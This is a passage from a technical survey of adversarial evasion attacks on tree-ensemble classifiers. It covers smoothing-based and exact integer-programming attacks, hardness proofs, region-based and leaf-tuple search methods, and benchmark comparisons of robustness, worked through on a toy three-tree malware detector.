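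A similar approach works for Fuzzy ARTMAP, a classifier that makes a hard decision by assigning each input to a single winning category. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), an attack that replaced this decision with a smooth one was stronger on all four image data sets than an attack on the hard version.

Some designers build soft tests into the deployed model, so an attacker has a gradient without making a copy. *Trustworthy Tree-based Machine Learning by MoS2 Flash-based Analog CAM* (2025) describes hardware for such trees and reports that they resist adversarial attacks better than ordinary trees. However, the attack in that experiment applied random voltages to the trees' top nodes and didn't follow the gradient, so the result is weak evidence of robustness against gradient-based attacks.

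### FOCUS and the search for a small change

STA looks for any change within fixed limits that causes the model to make a mistake, without favoring smaller changes. *FOCUS* (Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same smoothing but also minimizes the distance between the original input and the changed one. It produces counterfactual explanations of decisions, such as "you would have been approved for the loan if your income had been €1,000 higher." Finding one is mathematically almost the same problem as evasion, but the purpose is to inform the person rather than to fool the model.

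FOCUS replaces each test with a sigmoid and converts the ensemble's output into smooth class probabilities. It then uses gradient descent to minimize

[1 if the original model still gives the old label, otherwise 0] × P(old label) + β × d(x, x′),

where P is the smoothed copy's probability, d is the distance from the original input, and β sets how much the distance matters.

The bracket deals with the mismatch between the copy and the original. It keeps the prediction term active as long as the original trees give the old label, even if the copy's label has already changed. Once the original label flips, only the distance term remains, and it pulls the input back. In the three-tree example, the prediction term switches off at (0.52, 0.40). The distance term then moves both features toward (0.62, 0.30) until x2 falls below 0.40, which makes the score positive again and restores the prediction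 term. In the experiments by Lucic and colleagues, the average distance likewise rose until every input had a valid counterfactual, then began to fall.

This check on the original model matters because the copies agreed with the originals on only 70% to 95.4% of the test inputs. FOCUS still found a valid counterfactual for every input in all 42 settings. These settings covered four data sets and included single trees, random forests and AdaBoost, another kind of boosted ensemble.

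FOCUS often found smaller changes than Feature Tweaking, which moves an input into a leaf that flips one tree's prediction. Its average distance was significantly lower in 20 of 36 settings and higher in 8. FOCUS did best on ensembles, where flipping one tree often doesn't change the overall prediction. Feature Tweaking usually did better on single trees, where flipping the tree is enough. FOCUS also had a lower average distance than DACE, a method based on integer programming, in five of six settings. But DACE doesn't minimize distance alone, since it also penalizes unusual-looking inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how close FOCUS came to the smallest possible change.

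The method also needs careful tuning. Lucic and colleagues chose the steepness of the sigmoids, the temperature of the class probabilities, β and the learning rate to get a valid result for every input and the smallest average distance. When Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tried the published code, they couldn't get counterfactuals for all 10 test inputs per data set and left FOCUS out of their comparison. Most of their forests were far deeper than those Lucic and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference, but the failure suggests that the perfect success rate doesn't always carry over to other models.

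Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, list smoothing among the heuristics for this problem and warn that such heuristics can produce changes more than 10 times as large as the smallest one. It is less clear how far FOCUS overshoots. In the experiments in *Counterfactual Maps*, the average distances of three heuristics other than FOCUS reached up to 4.8 times the exact minimum.

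## How small is the smallest change that evades a tree ensemble?

Greedy search and attacks using smoothed trees both find an evading input, but not necessarily the closest one. Finding out how much closer an attacker could get requires computing the minimal evasion distance. The three-tree detector has only nine cells to check, but for an ensemble of hundreds of trees, no known method is fast in every case.

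### Why the general problem is hard

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding an input with a positive score, at any distance from the original, is NP-complete. This means a proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast way to find one would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

Their proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three yes/no variables. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Given a formula with m clauses, the construction works as follows:

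1. Give each variable its own feature, and read a value above 0.5 as "true".
2. Build one tree per clause, which tests the clause's three variables one after another.
3. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false. In the example, that path has a false, b false and c true. Give the leaf at its end the value −m.
4. Give every other leaf the value +1.

Suppose the formula has 10 clauses. If an input makes all of them true, every tree outputs +1 and the score is 10. If it makes one clause false, the score is 9 − 10 = −1, and each further false clause lowers it more. The score is therefore positive exactly when the input solves the formula. A malware author needs a negative score, and reversing the sign of every leaf makes the score negative exactly when the input solves the formula.

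A real attacker usually knows an input that passes, because any file the detector accepts will do, but this doesn't make the closest one easy to find. Suppose every tree in the construction first tests an extra feature and outputs +1 if that feature is above 100. It is then easy to find distant inputs with a positive score, but deciding whether there is one nearby still means solving the formula.

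This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues note that the ensembles produced by ordinary training may be easier to evade than the ones in the proof. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), finding the smallest change takes polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. K trees with L leaves each have at most L^K combinations of one leaf per tree, so an attacker can check them all when K is small. The same paper also proves W[1]-hardness, which is strong evidence that the exponent in the running time has to grow with the number of trees.

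### Models with an easy minimum

In a single tree, each leaf covers one box. The attacker can measure the distance from the input to every box with the other label and pick the closest. Measuring the distance to a box takes one pass over the features, leaving each feature that is already within the box's range where it is and moving any other to the nearer border. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gave a linear-time algorithm for the L-infinity distance, and *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended it to other ℓp distances.

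This method works immediately on Tree C alone, where the greedy attack finds no useful first move. The tree's only negative leaf covers the box with x1 below 0.55 and x2 at least 0.35. From the attacker's file at (0.62, 0.30), the closest point of that box is 0.07 away in x1 and 0.05 away in x2, so the minimal distance is 0.07 under L-infinity and 0.12 under L1.

Decision stumps, which are trees with only one test, like trees A and B, are also easy under some distances. The score of an ensemble of stumps is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, each feature can move by up to ε regardless of how much the others move, so the attacker can find the lowest value of each function separately and add them up. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) show in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that this takes O(T log T)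 time for T stumps, mostly to sort the thresholds.

With Trees A and B alone, the file's score is 2. A budget below 0.10 doesn't reach any threshold. At 0.10, x2 reaches 0.40, Tree B drops to −1.2 and the score becomes −0.2, so the minimal L-infinity distance is 0.10. The method no longer works when Tree C is added, because the effect of lowering x1 then depends on x2.

For stumps under L0, Wang and colleagues compute the largest drop in score that each feature can cause, then change the features with the largest drops. The greedy attack picks features in the same order, so it finds the exact minimum for stumps.

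The smallest change is harder to find under L1 and L2, even for stumps, because changes to all the features count toward one total distance. Each threshold the attacker crosses adds to that distance and lowers the score. Choosing the best combination is the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Wang and colleagues prove that the two problems are equally hard by turning each item into a stump, where the item's value becomes the drop in score and its weight becomes the distance needed to cross the threshold. They also offer a faster method that rounds distances to a fixed precision and gives a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest change.

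| Model | L-infinity | L0 | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single tree** | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| **Ensemble of stumps** | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| **Ensemble of deeper trees** | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Some deeper ensembles are exceptions to the last row. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) builds on a restricted class called large-spread ensembles. If their trees decide by majority vote, a tester can analyze each tree separately and combine the results in polynomial time. But if the trees are boosted, the problem is still NP-hard for distances such as L1 and L2. Ordinary training software doesn't produce large-spread ensembles, so finding the exact minimum for most deployed models requires a search.

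### The exact attack

Kantchelian and colleagues translate the trees into a mixed integer linear program and leave the search to a solver. The solver minimizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them, and some of the variables must be whole numbers. Fast commercial solvers exist because companies use these programs for scheduling and logistics.

The translation starts with a variable for each threshold, which is 1 if the feature is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The three-tree detector needs four:

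- p₁ for x1 below 0.5
- p₂ for x1 below 0.55
- q₁ for x2 below 0.35
- q₂ for x2 below 0.4

The attacker's file has p₁ = p₂ = 0 and q₁ = q₂ = 1. If several trees contain the same test, they share a variable. Not every combination makes sense, since a number below 0.5 is also below 0.55. Two ordering constraints rule out the contradictions:

p₁ ≤ p₂ and q₁ ≤ q₂.

Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. Let A₁ and A₂ stand for Tree A's leaves with the values −1 and +1, and B₁ and B₂ for Tree B's leaves with +1 and −1.2. Tree C has C₁ for the leaf with large x1 (+0.5), C₂ for the other +0.5 leaf and C₃ for the −1.5 leaf. The leaf constraints are

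- A₁ = p₁ and A₁ + A₂ = 1
- B₁ = q₂ and B₁ + B₂ = 1
- C₂ + C₃ = p₂ and C₁ + C₂ + C₃ = 1
- C₂ ≤ q₁ ≤ 1 − C₃.

The sums ensure that the input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree. The last line handles Tree C's lower test. If the input reaches C₂, q₁ must be 1, and if it reaches C₃, q₁ must be 0. If it reaches C₁, it never meets this test, so q₁ can be either. Kantchelian and colleagues don't require the leaf variables to be whole numbers, because the constraints force them to 0 or 1 once the threshold variables are whole. This gives the solver fewer whole-number variables to handle.

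The misclassification constraint says that the detector no longer flags the file:

−A₁ + A₂ + B₁ − 1.2B₂ + 0.5C₁ + 0.5C₂ − 1.5C₃ ≤ 0.

What remains is the distance. If a feature has to move into another interval, the cheapest choice is that interval's nearest border. So each feature has only a few possible costs, and a weighted sum of the threshold variables can express them. Moving x1 from 0.62 to just below 0.55 costs 0.07, and going on to just below 0.5 costs another 0.05. Raising x2 from 0.30 to 0.35 costs 0.05, and so does going on to 0.40. The L1 distance is therefore

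0.07p₂ + 0.05p₁ + 0.05(1 − q₁) + 0.05(1 − q₂).

For L0, any change to a feature counts as 1, which gives p₂ + (1 − q₁). For L2, the program minimizes the squared distance, because squares can be added up feature by feature. For L-infinity, the program adds a variable b, requires each feature's change to be at most b, and minimizes b.

The three cells with a negative score have the following distances from the file:

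| Cell | Score | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x1 from 0.5 to below 0.55, x2 at least 0.4** | −1.7 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.122 | 0.10 |
| **x1 below 0.5, x2 from 0.35 to below 0.4** | −1.5 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.130 | 0.12 |
| **x1 below 0.5, x2 at least 0.4** | −3.7 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.156 | 0.12 |

The minimal evasion distance is two features under L0, 0.17 under L1, about 0.122 under L2 and 0.10 under L-infinity. Two cells are equally close under L1. The L-infinity minimum is attainable, for example at (0.54, 0.40). The L1 and L2 distances can be approached but not reached, because x1 has to end up strictly below a threshold.

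The greedy attack ended in the cell with a score of −3.7, which is the farthest of the three cells, or tied for farthest, under every distance. The step against the smoothed gradient, to (0.52, 0.40), is optimal under L-infinity, but its L1 distance of 0.20 is larger than necessary.

### How the solver proves that nothing is closer

Solvers for these programs use branch and bound. They first let the threshold variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve. For the L1 distance in the example, the relaxed solution sets p₁ and p₂ to about 0.40 and q₁ and q₂ to about 0.60, at a distance of 0.089. This solution isn't an attack, because a real input is either below a threshold or not. But every real evading input also satisfies the relaxed constraints, so none can be closer than 0.089.

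The solver then picks a variable and tries both values. Setting p₁ to 1 raises the lower bound to 0.132, and setting it to 0 raises the bound to 0.101. The solver keeps splitting each branch in this way. Once it has found an evading input at 0.17, it can drop any branch whose bound is at least that high. When no branches remain, 0.17 is the proven minimum. If the user stops the solver early, the minimum lies between the lowest bound among the remaining branches and the value for the best input found so far.

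The program grows only linearly with the size of the model, but solving it can take a very long time for large ensembles. Many users therefore ask only whether an evading input exists within a given distance. Cascioli and colleagues, for example, run the attack with a maximum L-infinity distance and a time limit, so it returns an evading input, a proof that none exists within that distance, or a timeout.

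The same format can include rules about which inputs are possible. Suppose K features record a file's type, and exactly one of them is 1 in any real file. Let each feature's threshold variable be 1 when the feature is 0. Kantchelian and colleagues add the constraint that these variables sum to K − 1, so the solver never returns a file with two types.

Another exact approach, besides integer programming, is to convert a random forest into logical circuits. Ji and Darwiche (2026) do this in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, and use the circuits to compute how robust a decision is and to list all the shortest ways to flip it, whereas an integer program normally returns just one.

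### Exact results for ordinary boosted trees

Andriushchenko and Hein used a version of the exact attack on boosted trees of depth 4. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, set a limit on the L-infinity size of the change for each data set, and counted the test inputs that the model already misclassified or would misclassify after some change within that limit.

They also used a bound that takes much less computation. It adds up the worst leaf value each tree can reach within the budget. In the three-tree detector, Tree A can't change until the budget exceeds 0.12, and Tree B can't change until it reaches 0.10. With a budget below 0.10, the score is therefore at least 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, even if Tree C outputs its lowest value. This proves, without a solver, that the minimal L-infinity distance is at least 0.10. In general, the worst leaves of different trees may require incompatible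 inputs, and the bound then overstates how far the score can fall.

The table shows the results for trees with ordinary training.

| Data | Budget | Error without attack | Exact error under attack | Tree-by-tree bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breast cancer** | 0.3 | 0.7% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| **Diabetes** | 0.05 | 22.7% | 55.2% | 61.7% |
| **cod-rna** (genetics) | 0.025 | 3.4% | 37.6% | 47.1% |
| **Digits**, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.4% | 89.6% | 100% |
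| **Shoes**, sandal or sneaker | 0.1 | 1.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| **Traffic signs**, speed limit 100 or roadworks | 0.031 | 0.9% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| **Traffic signs**, speed limit 30 or 70 | 0.031 | 14.2% | 31.4% | 32.6% |

On the genetics data, changing each feature by at most 2.5% of its range flipped the model's prediction for about 35% of the inputs it had classified correctly. On one pair of traffic signs, a slightly higher limit flipped only about 5%. The smallest change that evades the model therefore depends heavily on the data, even when the model type and depth are the same. A limit of 0.3 allows a large change to a medical measurement, so the 81.0% on breast cancer is less alarming than it looks.

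### The 2016 comparison with other models

We can't tell from these numbers whether trees are worse than other models, but Kantchelian and colleagues compared them in 2016 using the 2s and 6s from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. They trained seven models on 11,876 images and tested them on 1,990. Then they picked 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would fool each model.

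| Model | Test error | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| **Boosted trees**, 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| **Random forest**, 80 trees of depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| **Linear model**, L1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| **Linear model**, L2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| **Max-ensemble** of linear classifiers | 0.20% | exact |
| **Neural network**, three hidden layers | 0.25% | upper bounds |
| **Kernel SVM** | 0.25% | upper bounds |

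The max-ensemble has 30 linear classifiers per digit and compares the highest score for each digit. The kernel SVM (support vector machine) classifies an image by its similarity to certain training images.

The two tree models were the least robust under all four distances. Kantchelian and colleagues describe the changes that fooled these models under L1 and L2 as negligible. The kernel SVM seemed hardest to evade, and the neural network and the max-ensemble performed about equally well. More accurate models were not necessarily more robust. The trees were easier to fool than the linear models, even though they made only four or five mistakes on the test set and the linear models made around 30.

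Kantchelian and colleagues attacked the neural network and the SVM with gradient descent, or with a coordinate search under L0, and neither method proves that no closer evasion exists. The true minimal distances for those two models could be smaller, so the benchmark may exaggerate their advantage over trees. The max-ensemble provides stronger evidence because its distances are exact. It was harder to evade than the forest, with matching accuracy.

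*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lends some support to the SVM's high rank. On image and tabular data, kernel models were consistently more robust than neural networks with standard training, by up to 70 percentage points in some two-class tasks. The study included no trees and relied on attacks that can miss evading inputs closer to the original.

The larger weakness of the 2016 benchmark is that it covers only one image task with two classes, and people mostly use tree ensembles for other kinds of data. Kantchelian and colleagues also chose each model's settings to minimize error on the test set. They wanted the best version of each model, but this makes the error rates look better than they would on new images. Because they selected for accuracy alone, a slightly less accurate forest with different settings might have been more robust.

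### Newer comparisons on tabular data

More recent work compares trees with neural networks on the kind of data trees are normally used for. It also includes tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that are pretrained on many synthetic tables and classify a new row using labeled examples supplied with it. These comparisons measure success rates within a budget, so they can't directly confirm or overturn the 2016 ranking.

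In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked nine models on data about credit applications, phishing web addresses and intensive-care patients. Their attack tries a gradient method first and then a genetic search, and it follows rules about which feature values can occur together. The table shows the percentage of positive-class inputs that each model classified correctly before and after the attack.

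| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random forest** | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| **XGBoost** | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| **TabPFNv2** (foundation model) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| **TabICL** (foundation model) | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| **STG** (neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
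| **VIME** (neural network) | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| **TabTransformer** (neural network) | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| **RLN** (neural network) | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| **TabNet** (neural network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |

Unlike in 2016, the trees don't come last. The random forest ranks second on credit and phishing but eighth on intensive care, where it missed half of the positive cases even without an attack. STG is the most robust model on all three data sets, while TabNet is near the bottom on each. The gaps among the neural networks are as large as any gap between them and the trees.

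But the attack is weaker against trees, because the gradient method doesn't run on them and only the genetic search is left. When Djilani and colleagues gave the random forest the inputs they had crafted against VIME on the credit data, its figure fell to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under the direct attack. So the search had missed many evading inputs within the budget. With 6.5%, the forest would rank behind XGBoost and both foundation models on that data set. An exact attack would have avoided this problem for the tree models.

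In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) used a surrogate neural network to attack XGBoost and two foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, and compared each attack with random noise of the same size. On one network-intrusion dataset (N-BaIoT), the attack's advantage over noise peaked at 52 percentage points for XGBoost, 54 for TabPFN-2.5 and 51 for TabICL. XGBoost reached its peak with the smallest budget, 0.1 standard deviations per feature, while the other two needed 0.3 and 0.5.

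The order was reversed on the other intrusion data set, CIC-IDS2017. TabICL had its largest gap at a budget of 0.05, TabPFN-2.5 at 0.2 and XGBoost at 0.3. At 0.5, random noise caused TabICL to misclassify inputs almost as often as the attack did.

Averages over many data sets can also mislead if the models' scores differ before the attack. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost under all eight kinds of perturbation, by 0.014 to 0.046 on average across about 49 data sets. But it was already ahead by 0.026 on clean data, and its lead was smaller than that under five of the perturbations. Several of the perturbations also corrupted the labeled examples instead of the input to be classified, which isn't evasion.

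## How do attacks use the training data and the leaves?

The exact attack proves that no closer input evades the model, but the solver can take minutes on a single input. Two faster attacks search for a nearby cell with the other label without proving that it is the closest. The region-based attack searches cells that contain training data. The leaf-tuple attack starts in any evading cell and moves closer to the original input by changing one tree's leaf at a time.

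### Searching every cell

In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) designed the region-based attack for any classifier that divides the input space into regions with flat borders and assigns one label to each. Tree ensembles do this, and so do nearest-neighbor classifiers, which give an input the label of the most similar training example. The exact version of the attack applies the exact method for single trees to cells instead of leaves. It finds the point closest to the original input in every cell that the model labels differently from that input, and returns the closest of these points. The cells cover the whole input space, so no closer input can evade the model. In the three-tree example, the attack returns a point at the minimal L-infinity distance of 0.10.

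Larger models have far too many cells for this, since T trees with L leaves each can have up to L^T leaf tuples. Yang and colleagues found that most of the tuples in their forests were contradictory and had no cell, but even the valid ones are too many. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted the cells of random forests on small data sets by adding one tree at a time and intersecting each existing cell with the new tree's leaves. The count passed a million after only a few trees.

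The exact region-based attack lacks the lower bounds that let an integer-programming solver skip large groups of cells. Yang and colleagues used the attack for single trees and judged both exact methods infeasible for their forests.

### Searching only the cells that contain data

The approximate version uses the training data to draw up a short list of cells. Every training example lies in some cell, and a benign example usually lies in a cell that the model labels benign. To disguise a malicious file, the attacker

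1. finds the benign training examples closest to it,
2. sends each of them through the trees to find its cell, and
3. computes the closest point of each cell and keeps the one that needs the smallest change.

Yang and colleagues searched 100 cells per input for random forests.

Suppose the closest benign training example for the toy detector is at (0.45, 0.70). Copying its features would change x2 by 0.40. But the attacker only has to reach the example's cell, which contains every input with x1 below 0.5 and x2 at least 0.4. The closest point in that cell has x1 just under 0.5 and x2 at 0.40, so the largest change to either feature is just over 0.12.

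The optimum, 0.10, is in the adjacent cell, where x1 is between 0.5 and 0.55. The attack never checks that cell because it contains no training examples.

A point found in this way is sure to evade the model only if the model classifies the training example correctly, although Yang and colleagues argue that every such point evades it. The toy detector would flag a benign example at (0.60, 0.45), because its cell has a score of 0.3, so an attacker should also check the model's label for each cell. Any file that the detector accepts lies in an evading cell, so an attacker with a collection of such files could use them instead of the training set.

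Yang and colleagues compared the region-based attack with the label-only attack by Cheng and colleagues on random forests, using nine data sets. The region-based attack found smaller L-infinity changes on five data sets and larger ones on three, and the two attacks tied on one. This is a modest result for an attack that uses the whole model and the training data. Both attacks may also have found changes well above the minimum, which Yang and colleagues could compute only for single trees. On single trees, the label-only attack's average change was between 1.3 and 2 times the minimum.

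The same shortcut was almost exact on nearest-neighbor classifiers that use one neighbor. The average distance was at most 0.003 above the exact minimum on all nine data sets. Each cell of such a classifier contains exactly one training example, so a list of training examples is also a complete list of cells, whereas most cells in a forest contain no data.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada measured how much an attacker loses by ignoring cells that contain no data points. Their method, LIRE, is meant for counterfactual explanations. It searches every cell that contains a data point and has the desired label. There can't be more of these cells than data points, so the search is fast. It took about 0.2 seconds on a forest trained on 55,000 handwritten digits.

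LIRE did less well on distance. An exact solver, which finds the minimum distance, finished on three of the data sets, with forests of 100 trees. LIRE's average L2 distance was about twice the minimum on two of them and about 11 times on Spambase, a collection of emails for training spam filters. These averages cover only 10 inputs per data set, but the gap on Spambase is too large to dismiss.

In tests on small forests, the number of cells increased exponentially as Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada added trees, but the number of cells with data soon reached its limit. They also point out that staying near the data makes the resulting inputs more likely to be realistic.

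### Changing one leaf at a time

The leaf-tuple attack by Zhang and colleagues can reach empty cells, and it needs no training data. It starts from any input that already evades the model, however distant, and repeats these steps:

1. List the valid leaf tuples that differ from the current one in exactly one tree.
2. Discard those that the model gives the original label.
3. Move to the remaining tuple whose cell is closest to the original input.
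4. Stop if none is closer than the current one.

The algorithm checks that a new leaf gives a valid tuple by testing whether the leaf's box overlaps the region shared by the other trees' boxes. Only one leaf value changes, so computing the new score takes one subtraction and one addition.

Suppose the attack on the toy detector starts where the region-based attack ended, with x1 just under 0.5 and x2 at 0.40. The input reaches Tree A's −1 leaf, Tree B's −1.2 leaf and Tree C's −1.5 leaf, at a distance of just over 0.12. There are four ways to change one leaf:

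| Tree | New leaf | Resulting cell | Score | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | +1 | x1 from 0.5 to below 0.55, x2 at least 0.4 | −1.7 | 0.10 |
| **B** | +1 | x1 below 0.5, x2 from 0.35 to below 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.12 |
| **C** | +0.5, x1 at least 0.55 | none, contradicts Tree A | – | – |
| **C** | +0.5, x2 below 0.35 | none, contradicts Tree B | – | – |

Only the change in Tree A brings the input closer, so the attack moves to that cell. From there, changing Tree B's leaf gives a score of 0.5, and changing Tree C's gives 0.3, so the detector would flag the file in both cases. Changing Tree A's leaf back would increase the distance. The search stops at a distance of 0.10, the exact minimum.

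Zhang and colleagues also tried a more thorough search that considers every leaf of every tree. For each leaf, the search moves the input to the closest point of that leaf's box, which may also change the leaves the input reaches in the other trees. On boosted trees for handwritten digits, this reduced the average L2 distance from 0.108 to 0.081, but it took 2.37 seconds per image instead of 0.105.

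### Why most trees don't need checking

In the first round of the example, the attack could have skipped Tree C. The current point has x1 just under 0.5, at the edge of Tree A's box, and x2 at 0.40, at the edge of Tree B's box. Tree C's box reaches up to 0.55 in x1 and down to 0.35 in x2, so it doesn't stop the point from moving closer to the file.

The same reasoning works for any ensemble:

1. To get closer to the original input, at least one feature has to move toward its original value.
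2. The current point is already the closest one in its cell, so this feature must be at the cell's border.
3. That border is the edge of some tree's box, and the feature can't cross it unless that tree's leaf changes.

Because the attack changes only one leaf per step, that leaf must belong to a tree whose box has an edge at the current point. Zhang and colleagues prove that checking these trees is enough to find every closer tuple that differs by one leaf.

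This avoids most of the work. The model for HIGGS, a particle-physics data set, has 300 trees with a depth of 8, so there are up to 76,500 other leaves to try. On average, the current point was on the edge of a box in only 13.5 trees, and the attack examined 24 tuples per step. Each tree has few options because the boxes of the other 299 trees overlap only in a small region, and few of the tree's own thresholds cut through that region. On MNIST, the attack examined about 368 tuples per step and stopped after about 159 steps.

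The argument assumes that no two trees share a threshold. If two trees do share one, crossing it changes the leaf in both trees at once, and a search that can change only one leaf per step can't get past it. Shared thresholds are likely in image data, where a pixel has at most 256 possible values. Zhang and colleagues therefore let several leaves change in the same step if a single threshold causes all the changes.

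### Where the search gets stuck

The result depends on the starting point. Suppose the attack on the toy detector starts with x1 just under 0.5 and x2 at 0.35, where the score is −1.5 and the distance is again just over 0.12. Changing Tree A's leaf would reduce the distance but raise the score to 0.5. Changing Tree B's leaf would keep the score negative, but x1 would still have to stay below 0.5, so the distance wouldn't fall. The search stops at 0.12, although changing both leaves would reach the minimum of 0.10.

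To make this less likely, Zhang and colleagues run the attack from 20 random evading inputs and keep the best result. Before each run, a binary search along the line to the original input brings the starting point closer. In the toy example, this step alone would have taken the training example at (0.45, 0.70) into the best cell. When a run stops, the attack also tries up to 300 random jumps, each of which changes each feature with probability 0.1. If a jump lands on a closer evading input, the search continues from there.

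Zhang and colleagues can guarantee that no single leaf change helps, and also that certain combinations don't. Some single-leaf changes would bring the input closer but make the detector flag it again. No valid combination of these changes gives a closer evading input either, because the detector adds up the leaf scores. If the current score is −1, each of these changes must raise it by more than 1, since any one of them gets the file flagged. Several together raise the score even more, so the detector still flags the file.

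The guarantee doesn't cover a leaf that brings no improvement by itself. In the failed search above, Tree B's −1.2 leaf doesn't reduce the distance, but it lowers the score enough to make the change in Tree A possible. Such combinations matter in large models. On the 300-tree HIGGS model, half of the searches without random jumps ended at least 23 leaf changes away from the exact attack's solution.

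### Distances and running times

Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with the approximate region-based attack and the exact integer program. The table shows the average L-infinity distance for boosted trees with ordinary training, followed by the time per input. All features range from 0 to 1.

| Data | Features | Region-based | Leaf-tuple | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breast cancer** | 10 | 0.247 (0.0008 s) | 0.235 (0.001 s) | 0.222 (0.013 s) |
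| **Diabetes** | 8 | 0.113 (0.0009 s) | 0.059 (0.002 s) | 0.056 (0.084 s) |
| **covtype** (forest cover) | 54 | 0.086 (3.05 s) | 0.032 (0.038 s) | 0.028 (10 min) |
| **HIGGS** | 28 | 0.099 (55.3 s) | 0.004 (0.036 s) | 0.004 (52 min) |
| **webspam** (spam web pages) | 254 | 0.051 (0.72 s) | 0.001 (0.051 s) | 0.0008 (27.5 s) |
| **Fashion-MNIST** (clothing) | 784 | 0.607 (5.55 s) | 0.028 (0.37 s) | 0.013 (15 min) |
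| **MNIST** | 784 | 0.983 (4.11 s) | 0.029 (0.237 s) | 0.014 (375 s) |

The leaf-tuple attack's average was at most 25% above the minimum on the five non-image data sets and about twice the minimum on the two image data sets. The speedup grows with the size of the problem, from a factor of 13 on breast cancer to about 87,000 on HIGGS.

These ratios are approximate. The exact attack was so slow on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, covtype and HIGGS that Zhang and colleagues ran it on only 50 inputs, while the leaf-tuple averages cover 500. The apparent tie on HIGGS is partly due to rounding. Under L1, where the distances are larger, the leaf-tuple attack averaged 0.016 and the exact attack 0.013.

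Part of the gap on images may come from the L-infinity distance. If several pixels are tied for the largest change, moving only one of them back doesn't reduce the distance. Zhang and colleagues break ties using the L2 distance, so some of these moves still count as improvements. When they minimized the L2 distance throughout, the ratio was lower, at 1.67 on MNIST and 1.49 on Fashion-MNIST.

Random forests were easier to attack with both methods. On nine data sets, the leaf-tuple attack's average L-infinity distance was between 1.00 and 1.17 times the minimum. The exact attack took 21 seconds per input on the HIGGS forest, compared with 52 minutes on the boosted trees. The minimum changes were about as small as before, averaging 0.009 on MNIST.

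A large distance from the leaf-tuple attack is only weak evidence of robustness, since the search may have got stuck. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) faced this problem with two intrusion detectors. A search that changed one feature at a time had almost no effect: the random forest still detected 99.8% of the altered attack traffic, and XGBoost 99.3%. This search could have missed changes to several features together, so the study also solved the exact integer program, which confirmed that the trees were robust to the changes the study allowed.

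### Why training data helps little with images

On MNIST, the region-based attack averaged 0.983, so it typically turned at least one pixel from almost black to almost white, or the reverse. The minimum was about 70 times smaller, but on breast cancer the attack came within about 11% of the minimum.

One reason is that images of different digits are far apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that every MNIST test image was at least 0.812 away, in L-infinity distance, from the nearest training image of another digit. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives a minimum distance of 0.88 between classes in a sample of 10,000 MNIST images, but only 0.36 for Fashion-MNIST. The region-based attack also found smaller changes on Fashion-MNIST.

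These distances matter even though the attacker only has to reach the training image's cell, because cells in a large ensemble are small. In this model, the choice between two digits depends on 400 trees of depth 8, so an image passes up to 3,200 tests, or about four per pixel. To enter a training image's cell, the attacker has to match the results of all these tests, including those that contribute nothing to evasion. A single pixel that needs a large change makes the L-infinity distance large.

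The closest evading cell can share most of its leaves with the original image and differ only where that helps to change the decision. There may be no training image like this. The region-based attack appears to make many unnecessary changes, since its L1 distance on MNIST averaged 46.5, compared with 0.207 for the exact attack.

The breast-cancer model has only four trees of depth 6, so an input passes at most 24 tests. Its cells are much larger, and an attack makes few unnecessary changes when it moves an input into one that contains a training example.

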